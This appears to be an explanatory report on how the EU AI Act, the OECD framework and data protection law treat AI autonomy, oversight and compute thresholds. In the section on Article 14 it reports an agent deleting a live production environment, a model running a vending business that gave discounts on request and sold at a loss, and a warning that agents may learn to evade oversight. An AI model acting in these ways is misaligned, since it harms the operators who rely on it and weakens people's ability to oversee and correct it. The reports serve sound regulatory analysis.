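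Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, a chatbot that answers new employees' questions about company policy relates to employment, but it is not a recruitment system because it does not affect who gets hired. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses under certain conditions. A harmful use that is missing from the list stays outside the category until the Commission adds it.

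The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, since a person who checks the output does not change what the system is for. Article 14 instead makes human oversight one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Kazakhstan's autonomy levels, by contrast, depend on human involvement.

A provider also cannot avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third drafts a shortlist. The Commission would treat the three agents as one system because their joint output influences a decision about a person, even if the first agent would be exempt by itself. A tool that books interviews could still be exempt if it is genuinely separate and contributes nothing to the assessment.

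### What high-risk status requires, and when

The provider of a high-risk system has these main duties:

- manage the system's risks
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias
- write technical documentation
- make the system accurate, secure and open to human oversight
- run a quality management system
- complete a conformity assessment before sale
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents

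For regulated products, the conformity assessment is part of the existing product check. For listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and providers of other listed systems do the assessment themselves. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how a system could affect fundamental rights.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and took effect six days before the original deadline for listed uses. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for providers to follow. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

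Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider already has a system on the market when the duties start, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company therefore has some reason to release a hiring tool in November 2027 and leave it unchanged, although this would be hard with software that needs frequent updates.

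### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk category, even if its use is on the list, when it is meant to do only one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
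- prepare for an assessment

The exemption depends on how much the system influences a decision. Two of the conditions refer to work that a person has done, but only as evidence of that influence, so they don't conflict with the rule that human involvement makes no difference. For example, a tool that polishes the wording of a recruiter's finished evaluation doesn't change its substance, but one that scores applicants before the recruiter has read their CVs influences the decision, even if the recruiter is free to ignore the score.

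The European Commission gives the example of a background-check system that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but the Commission considers the system high-risk because employers with many applicants may exclude those with a bad label before anybody opens their files. The law firm Freshfields finds that the draft's examples consistently treat AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions about individuals.

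The difference between exempt and non-exempt software is sometimes small. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but software that labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is a judgment that could affect which documents the official reads carefully.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies before selling the system, when it may not know how much recruiters will defer to its output. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reassess the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

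A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. That person need not be the one the decision is about. Software that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions might otherwise be exempt, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This makes many systems easier to classify, because once a system with a listed use profiles anyone, its influence on the decision no longer matters.

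### How a CV-ranking tool becomes high-risk

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and shows recruiters the five best matches. Its category follows in five steps:

1. **Intended purpose.** The manual and the advertisements describe a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters, so that is its purpose.
2. **Prohibited practices.** Ranking applicants is not one of the nine.
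3. **Regulated products.** No law in Annex I covers recruitment software, so Article 6(1) does not apply.
4. **Listed uses.** Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The tool does both.
5. **Exemption.** Ranking people is an evaluation, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor mere preparation. The tool also profiles applicants, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

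The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV and often overrules the ranking. If the company removed the ranking and sold only the part that organises CVs in a searchable database, it could claim the exemption.

### What happens when a general agent does the same job

A recruiter at a small firm might upload 200 CVs to a general-purpose agent and ask it for the best five. The applicants would face much the same risk as before, but the agent's category would depend on what its provider has written about it.

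Under the European Commission's reading, an agent is high-risk from the day it goes on sale if its provider advertises it as able to do any office work and excludes nothing. This holds even for customers who use it only to book travel. Taken literally, this reading would cover many general-purpose assistants, since most can rank CVs and it is foreseeable that someone will ask them to. The provider can avoid the high-risk classification by clearly excluding hiring and the other listed uses in all its materials, even though the agent may be just as able to rank CVs.

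Article 25 may then shift the provider's duties to the recruiter's firm. A company takes on these duties when it changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk, or when it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The firm would have to manage risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for an agent it did not build. The company that built the agent would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

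It is unclear whether a single request is enough to change the intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider has specified, and a recruiter who types a prompt doesn't change those specifications. On this reading, the firm has only used the agent outside its purpose, and nobody has the provider's duties. On the other reading, the firm gives the agent a new purpose by making it part of the hiring process. This second reading fits the aim of Article 25 better, and it is more convincing if the firm saves the prompt and uses it for every vacancy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

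Even if the firm becomes the provider, it may be unable to comply because it knows little about how the developer trained the agent. The European Parliament and Council addressed this in 2026 by spelling out how the original provider must help. It must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it refuses. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion that keeps the agent out of the high-risk category can therefore exempt its developer from helping the firm. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information they will give the provider of a high-risk system, but it does not specify how that requirement fits with the exemption.

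Authorities would also have trouble noticing the problem, because a recruiter's prompt leaves no public trace, unlike a ranking tool that a company has to advertise in order to sell.

Legislators took a different approach in the ban on non-consensual sexual images. The ban can apply regardless of the provider's stated purpose if the harmful output is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. A similar rule for hiring would put the duties on the developer, which is much better placed to test and change the agent. But it would be harder to justify, because ranking applicants is legal and often useful, and a rule based on foreseeable use would cover almost every capable agent.

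## What work does autonomy already do in the EU AI Act, the OECD framework and data protection law?

Existing laws often mention autonomy but seldom use it to decide which rules apply. In the EU AI Act, autonomy is part of the definition of an AI system, it affects how much human oversight a high-risk system needs, and officials may consider it when they extend the Act's upper tiers. The OECD framework uses levels of autonomy to describe systems but attaches no duties to them. The main exception is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which sets special rules for when software makes an important decision about someone and no human takes part. Courts and regulators have had trouble deciding what counts as taking part, and they would have the same trouble with any law that used autonomy tiers.

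### A condition that almost every system meets

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act covers only systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require very little autonomy. A system qualifies even if a person types in every input, as long as it then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail to meet this requirement.

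Autonomy is a necessary condition in the guidelines, but most exclusions come from another requirement, that an AI system infer how to produce its outputs, for example by learning from data. The guidelines exclude a traditional chess program, which can play a whole game by itself, because it applies rules that programmers wrote in advance. A spam filter makes only one small judgment at a time, but it counts as an AI system because it learned from emails that people had labelled. More autonomy therefore doesn't make software more likely to count as AI. Counting as AI also has few consequences by itself, since the European Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems.

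The AI Act's definition of an AI system takes its wording from the OECD, whose current definition, adopted in November 2023, is nearly the same. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, which states that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. EU legislators moved autonomy into the list of properties a system must have, so the Commission had to explain how much was enough. Because the OECD had used the phrase to describe how much systems vary, it isn't surprising that the EU's requirement excludes so few of them.

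### The OECD's four levels

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) has five dimensions: the people and environment a system affects, its economic context, its data and input, its model, and its task and output. Autonomy belongs to the last of these. The framework has four levels of "action autonomy", which depend on what a person must do before the system acts. Software that handles refunds for a shop could be at any of them:

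| Action autonomy | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Produce an output that a person may use or ignore | Suggests whether to pay a refund |
| Low | Act if a person agrees | Pays when an employee clicks "approve" |
| Medium | Act unless a person vetoes it | Pays after an hour unless an employee stops it |
| High | Act without any person | Pays immediately |

Kazakhstan's statute would divide these cases differently, because its autonomy levels depend on whether a person can correct a decision. The last two versions would both have medium autonomy if the shop could cancel a payment.

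The OECD framework attaches no duties to its autonomy levels and doesn't combine its five dimensions into a score. That makes it easier to apply, since a company gains nothing by claiming low autonomy for software that has medium autonomy. It also means that high autonomy need not imply high risk. Software that pays small refunds by itself is less worrying than software that suggests prison sentences to a judge, even though the second has no action autonomy. The framework records that difference under the people affected.

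*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the OECD compared definitions of agentic AI with its own definition of an AI system. The OECD proposed distinguishing agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. This proposal also describes systems without setting rules for them.

### Autonomy and the duty of human oversight

Autonomy has a more practical effect in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page makes the oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

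- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The details depend on the system, except that when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

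Article 14's human oversight requirement applies only to systems that are high-risk because of their use or their role in a product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. A provider could therefore sell a very autonomous coding agent without any duty under Article 14, while a simple tool that scores exam papers would need human oversight.

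Even where Article 14 applies, critics doubt that it suits agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that it assumes people can understand what a system is doing and then halt or reverse it. An agent that places orders and makes payments may finish before anyone reacts, and some of its actions can't be undone. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. There may also be no obviously safe way to stop an agent. A factory robot can stop moving, but an agent that stops halfway through transferring a company's records may leave them in a worse condition than if it had continued.

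Their other objection is that control of agents depends less on human attention than on technical measures such as automated logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suitable products and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. A supervisor who approved sales one by one might have considered any single discount reasonable, and a program that tracked profit margins could have found the harmful pattern sooner.

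More autonomy also leaves an overseer less time to check each decision. If an agent makes 600 decisions an hour, its overseer has six seconds for each. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's autonomy, but people usually buy autonomous systems to spend less time overseeing them.

Nannini and colleagues come closest to defending the Act. They point out that legislators chose technology-neutral definitions so that they wouldn't have to rewrite the law whenever AI changed. In their view, the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and technical standards can supply the details. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and another draft covers logging, transparency and oversight together. Article 12 of the Act separately requires logging, and Article 14 allows providers to build technical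 safeguards into the system, which partly answers the complaint about human attention.

Article 14 also allows "a similar procedure" instead of a stop button, and it requires each oversight ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could limit how much an agent may spend, delay its payments for an hour, or make it ask before deleting anything. If no such measure works, a strict reading would keep the agent out of high-risk uses. That may be the right result for a system that decides who gets a loan or a job and can't be stopped safely.

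Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has limits. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that an agent may learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the delayed technical standards to address agents explicitly, starting with how a provider can meet the oversight requirement. This is a modest request and is compatible with a technology-neutral Act.

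Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that standards can't solve the problem, at least for general agents. Harm may come from a sequence of individually harmless actions, and a provider can't list in advance every sequence an agent might find. Faroldi would keep ordinary risk assessment for agents in confined settings, such as a coding agent that can't reach anything outside a test environment. More general agents would need to treat legal rules as reasons for action, much as people do. But Faroldi concedes that observers can't reliably tell an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies with it, which leaves regulators without a clear way to decide which agents meet this requirement. A similar difficulty led Cohen and colleagues to reject safety tests for advanced planning agents.

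There is less evidence than one might expect about whether human oversight works. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, claims there is none. Whether oversight works depends partly on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has the job of pressing it, but only an experiment can measure how often that person notices a mistake in time.

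### Where officials may take autonomy into account

The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, and Article 7 of the Act gives it eleven criteria for judging the risk. One is how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that might cause harm. Others include the number of people affected, how dependent they are on the outcome, and how easily someone can correct it.

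Autonomy has limited influence on which uses the Commission can add to the AI Act's high-risk list. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight areas already listed and is at least as risky as the uses there. Software development isn't one of those areas, so the Commission couldn't add it, however autonomous coding agents became. If the Commission did add a use because of autonomy, the entry would still normally cover every system with that intended purpose, including those that do nothing without a person's approval.

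Autonomy is also a factor in the systemic-risk tier for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Annex XIII, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, gives seven criteria. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one concerns compute. Point (e) covers tests of the model's capabilities, how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.

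Point (e) contains versions of all three properties in the Future of Life Institute's tiers, but the Commission weighs them instead of counting them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the decision as "an overall assessment", so strong autonomy doesn't add a fixed amount to a score, and a model with weak autonomy can still qualify.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, goes a little further and states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Autonomy is unlikely to be decisive on its own, because a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A weak model would not qualify even if it could run unattended for days. Autonomy is more likely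 to matter in a close case, such as a model just below the compute threshold that is unusually good at completing long tasks with tools.

Even then, the Commission would have to decide whose tools count toward a model's autonomy. Developers often release a model by itself, and other companies connect it to a browser or a payment system. If the Commission looked only at the tools that came with the model, a developer could make the model appear less autonomous by leaving them out. Aguirre's version of the tiers addresses this problem by counting what a system "can easily be made to" do.

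The Commission does not appear to have designated any model because of its autonomy. Any designation should be public, since the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (July 2026) mentions no designations, and it reports that the panel of scientists who can recommend them had only recently met for the first time. The best-known candidate below the threshold may be ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating it partly because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and does not base the argument on ESM3's autonomy.

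A model's autonomy matters more once the model is in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission notes that the provider must then consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when managing risk. As under Article 14, something else triggers the duty, and autonomy affects how much the provider has to do.

### When the absence of a person is the trigger

GDPR Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the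 decision.

Because of the word "solely", a lender could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every result and arguing that a human had made the decision. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber employees had taken part, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

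In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a harder case, about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, and argued that it just supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

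The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was poor. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

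The ruling puts less weight on whether a person took part and more on **decision influence**, meaning how strongly a system's output determines what is decided or done. The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks depends on much the same thing. Influence is a better guide to what happens to the applicant, but it is harder for the company producing the score to know in advance. One bank might refuse everyone with a low score while another treats the score as one fact among many, so SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. The Court also didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

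California has moved in the other direction. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From January 1, 2027, businesses must notify people before using this technology, explain it on request and, with several exceptions, let them opt out.

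Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by producing a score used as the main factor, but the agency dropped that part. A lender that followed SCHUFA's scores almost every time could therefore fall outside California's rules if a competent employee actually reviewed each file. California's separate rules on employment discrimination also cover systems that only facilitate a human decision.

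The test can be difficult to apply. Suppose a recruiter uses software to rank 200 CVs, reads the top five carefully and never opens the other 195. A person was clearly involved in choosing among the five, but the software alone eliminated everyone else, so the business would probably owe California's duties to those 195 applicants. If it tried to avoid those duties by having the recruiter glance at every CV, a regulator would have to decide whether a few seconds per file amounted to a review.

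### What this experience implies for autonomy tiers

A tier that depends on human involvement is easy to leave if a nominal reviewer counts as involvement. The Future of Life Institute's test and Kazakhstan's low level both have this weakness. Legislators can define oversight more strictly, as California did, but whether oversight meets the definition then depends on the reviewer's knowledge, authority and time. These depend on the organisation using the system and can differ between two customers with identical software.

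This is less of a problem for the GDPR and California's rules, which mostly place duties on the organisation that makes the decision. That organisation can see how its own employees work, but a provider that has to know its tier before it sells a product can't see how its customers' employees will work. The provider could still be responsible for what it controls, such as whether the product can act without approval at all, but then a product that can would be in the higher tier even if every customer kept the approval step on.

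Article 22 also requires that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A spam filter deletes messages without human review, but the article doesn't cover it because the effect on any one person is usually small. The Future of Life Institute could add a similar condition, but its tiers would then depend partly on use.

The comparison is weaker for the kind of harm that Kiro caused, because Article 22 protects people who are the subject of a decision, and an agent that deletes a production environment has not made a decision about a person. Asking whether a human took part would not help much either, since an employee may have started the agent, given it access and approved its general plan. A tier for such agents would need to specify which actions require approval, and could reasonably require it for deleting a database but not for reading one.

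## How does the EU's compute threshold work, and how well does training compute track danger?

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models by training compute. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it belongs in the systemic-risk tier, where its provider must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is easy to apply early because a provider knows how much compute it used, even though it can't see how closely its customers supervise the system. The threshold still identifies the companies with the most capable models, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is. It is getting worse because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

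### How a model enters the tier

Under the current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The compute threshold means the Commission doesn't have to prove that a model above it is among the most capable.

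A model below the threshold can still belong in the tier. If a developer matched the leading models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities, and the developer would have to notify the Commission just as it would above the threshold. But the developer would have to recognize from its own test results that the model qualified, and the Commission might have trouble proving that it should have recognized this.

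A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The deadline is early because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, developers plan large training runs carefully and allocate the computation in advance. A company that reserves enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission.

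The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it has to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a run that went badly could submit poor test scores, but promising to sell an excellent model only to accountants would not be enough. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the tier.

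The Commission can also designate a model itself under Annex XIII. Besides autonomy, the criteria that Mishcon de Reya reproduces include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the number of users. The Commission can also designate a model if its provider should have notified the Commission and didn't. According to the Commission, a provider can ask it to reconsider a designation only after six months and only with new reasons.

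### What the provider must then do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Article 55 adds four duties for the systemic-risk tier:

- test the model, including by red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks
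- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

The Commission told Xinhua that the risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights (*EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). None of the four duties requires the provider to get permission before training or release, so this tier is much less strict than RT-2 and RT-3 in the Future of Life Institute's proposal.

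The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament's research service points out that only such standards would create a legal presumption that a provider complies. Following the code gives a company good evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it.

### Counting to 10^25

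The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. One method starts from the model's architecture. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

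Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The developer then uses a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, to generate another trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions, and trains the first model on them. Generating each token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the larger model isn't being trained.

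| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing the practice material | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Training on that material | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The model now exceeds the threshold because the rules count the computation in the second row. Without that row, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the Act's presumption would not apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that most published estimates cover only the final run of initial training. The EU counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model that appears well below the threshold in a public database may therefore exceed it under the Act.

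The European Commission's annex also describes a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity that the training used. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of capacity perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach the 10^25 threshold after 29 days. A provider may use either method, as long as it believes the estimate is within 30 percent of the true figure. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

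The guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models, and another 126 that may be above the threshold.

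According to The Stack, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP, which few companies could afford. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines let it use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier.

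This rule protects the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But a small modification can still be dangerous. Someone who fine-tunes an openly available model until it stops refusing requests for help with cyberattacks needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute, so they would not become a provider under this test.

### The case for compute as a first filter

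The main argument for the threshold is that training compute gives an earlier warning of what a model can do. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after release, when someone may already have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, released four years earlier, and anyone who knew that figure in advance could have guessed that GPT-4 would be far more capable.

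Training compute predicts a model's specific abilities less reliably than its average error in predicting text. The average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but specific abilities can appear quite suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because a nearly working cyberattack is also very different from a working one.

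Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that compute is harder to game than a test score, because a developer that cuts training compute and changes nothing else usually gets a weaker model. The threshold also spares small developers because compute costs money. At Heim's assumed price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, the 29-day run above would cost about $12.5 million before salaries and failed experiments. That is far more than most university departments can afford, but a well-funded start-up could pay it, and the price falls as chips improve.

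Outsiders can check compute in principle, but in practice regulators depend on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that no jurisdiction could independently verify the figures by technical means. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested this method against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud billing records don't help when a developer uses its own data centre. Chips that count their own operations would help, but they would take years to develop and spread.

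Heim thinks that crossing the threshold should trigger closer examination and that the results should decide what else a developer has to do, but does not claim that compute measures risk. Heim and Leonie Koessler developed this position later in 2024 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they describe compute as an initial filter. Many harms, such as unfair hiring, would still be left to rules about use.

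The EU's tier mostly follows this advice. How much a provider must do to reduce risks depends on the risks it finds, and a provider whose model turns out to be weak can try to leave the tier. But all four duties apply at once, so a provider has to secure its model and report incidents whatever the test results.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, published the best-known criticism in July 2024. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had set were likely to fail. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so a number such as 10^25 had little scientific basis.

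Hooker's evidence included small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model from September 2023. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula. Llama has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifth of Falcon's compute.

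The comparison is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold but a weaker one against using compute at all, because Llama was newer and its developers had better data and methods. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable, and Heim's argument depends only on that. Two of Hooker's own proposals still use compute. One would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves with the models released each year, and the other would combine compute with other measures of risk.

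*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but few defenders of thresholds believe that. A filter only needs a reasonably strong correlation between compute and capability. It is more useful to ask how much capability a developer can now get below 10^25 FLOP, and there are four main ways to get more.

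### More ability from less training

The most famous example of more efficient training is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 the company turned this model into DeepSeek-R1 by training it to reason. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, solved 79.2 percent. The extra training probably did not use enough compute to bring R1's total up to the threshold.

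*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, the 29 months between the Act's publication in July 2024 and December 2026 would allow just over three doublings, or a factor of about nine, so a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from mid-2024 with roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This extrapolates from an estimate that is several years old, and progress may not be steady, but even half that rate would matter because the threshold hasn't changed.

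A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the same competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek had the small model learn to reason by trial and error instead. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, training on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold.

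The EU's method counts the computation used to produce synthetic data, which is why the practice material in the worked example mattered. It doesn't count the much larger amount used to train the stronger model. Aguirre's accounting rule for RT-4 would add that amount, so a distilled model could fall in the same tier as the model it learned from. This rule would cover far more models and would be hard to apply when a developer buys answers from a competitor that keeps its training compute secret.

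A model can use more computation when it runs, either by thinking longer about a problem or by trying it many times. R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, solved 71 percent of the competition problems when it answered once. With no further training, it solved 86.7 percent when DeepSeek had it answer 64 times and took the most common answer. Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but needs only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with computation as it runs. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and probably too large for many tasks. Taking the most common answer works well when answers are easy to compare, as in mathematics, but much less well for writing a convincing letter.

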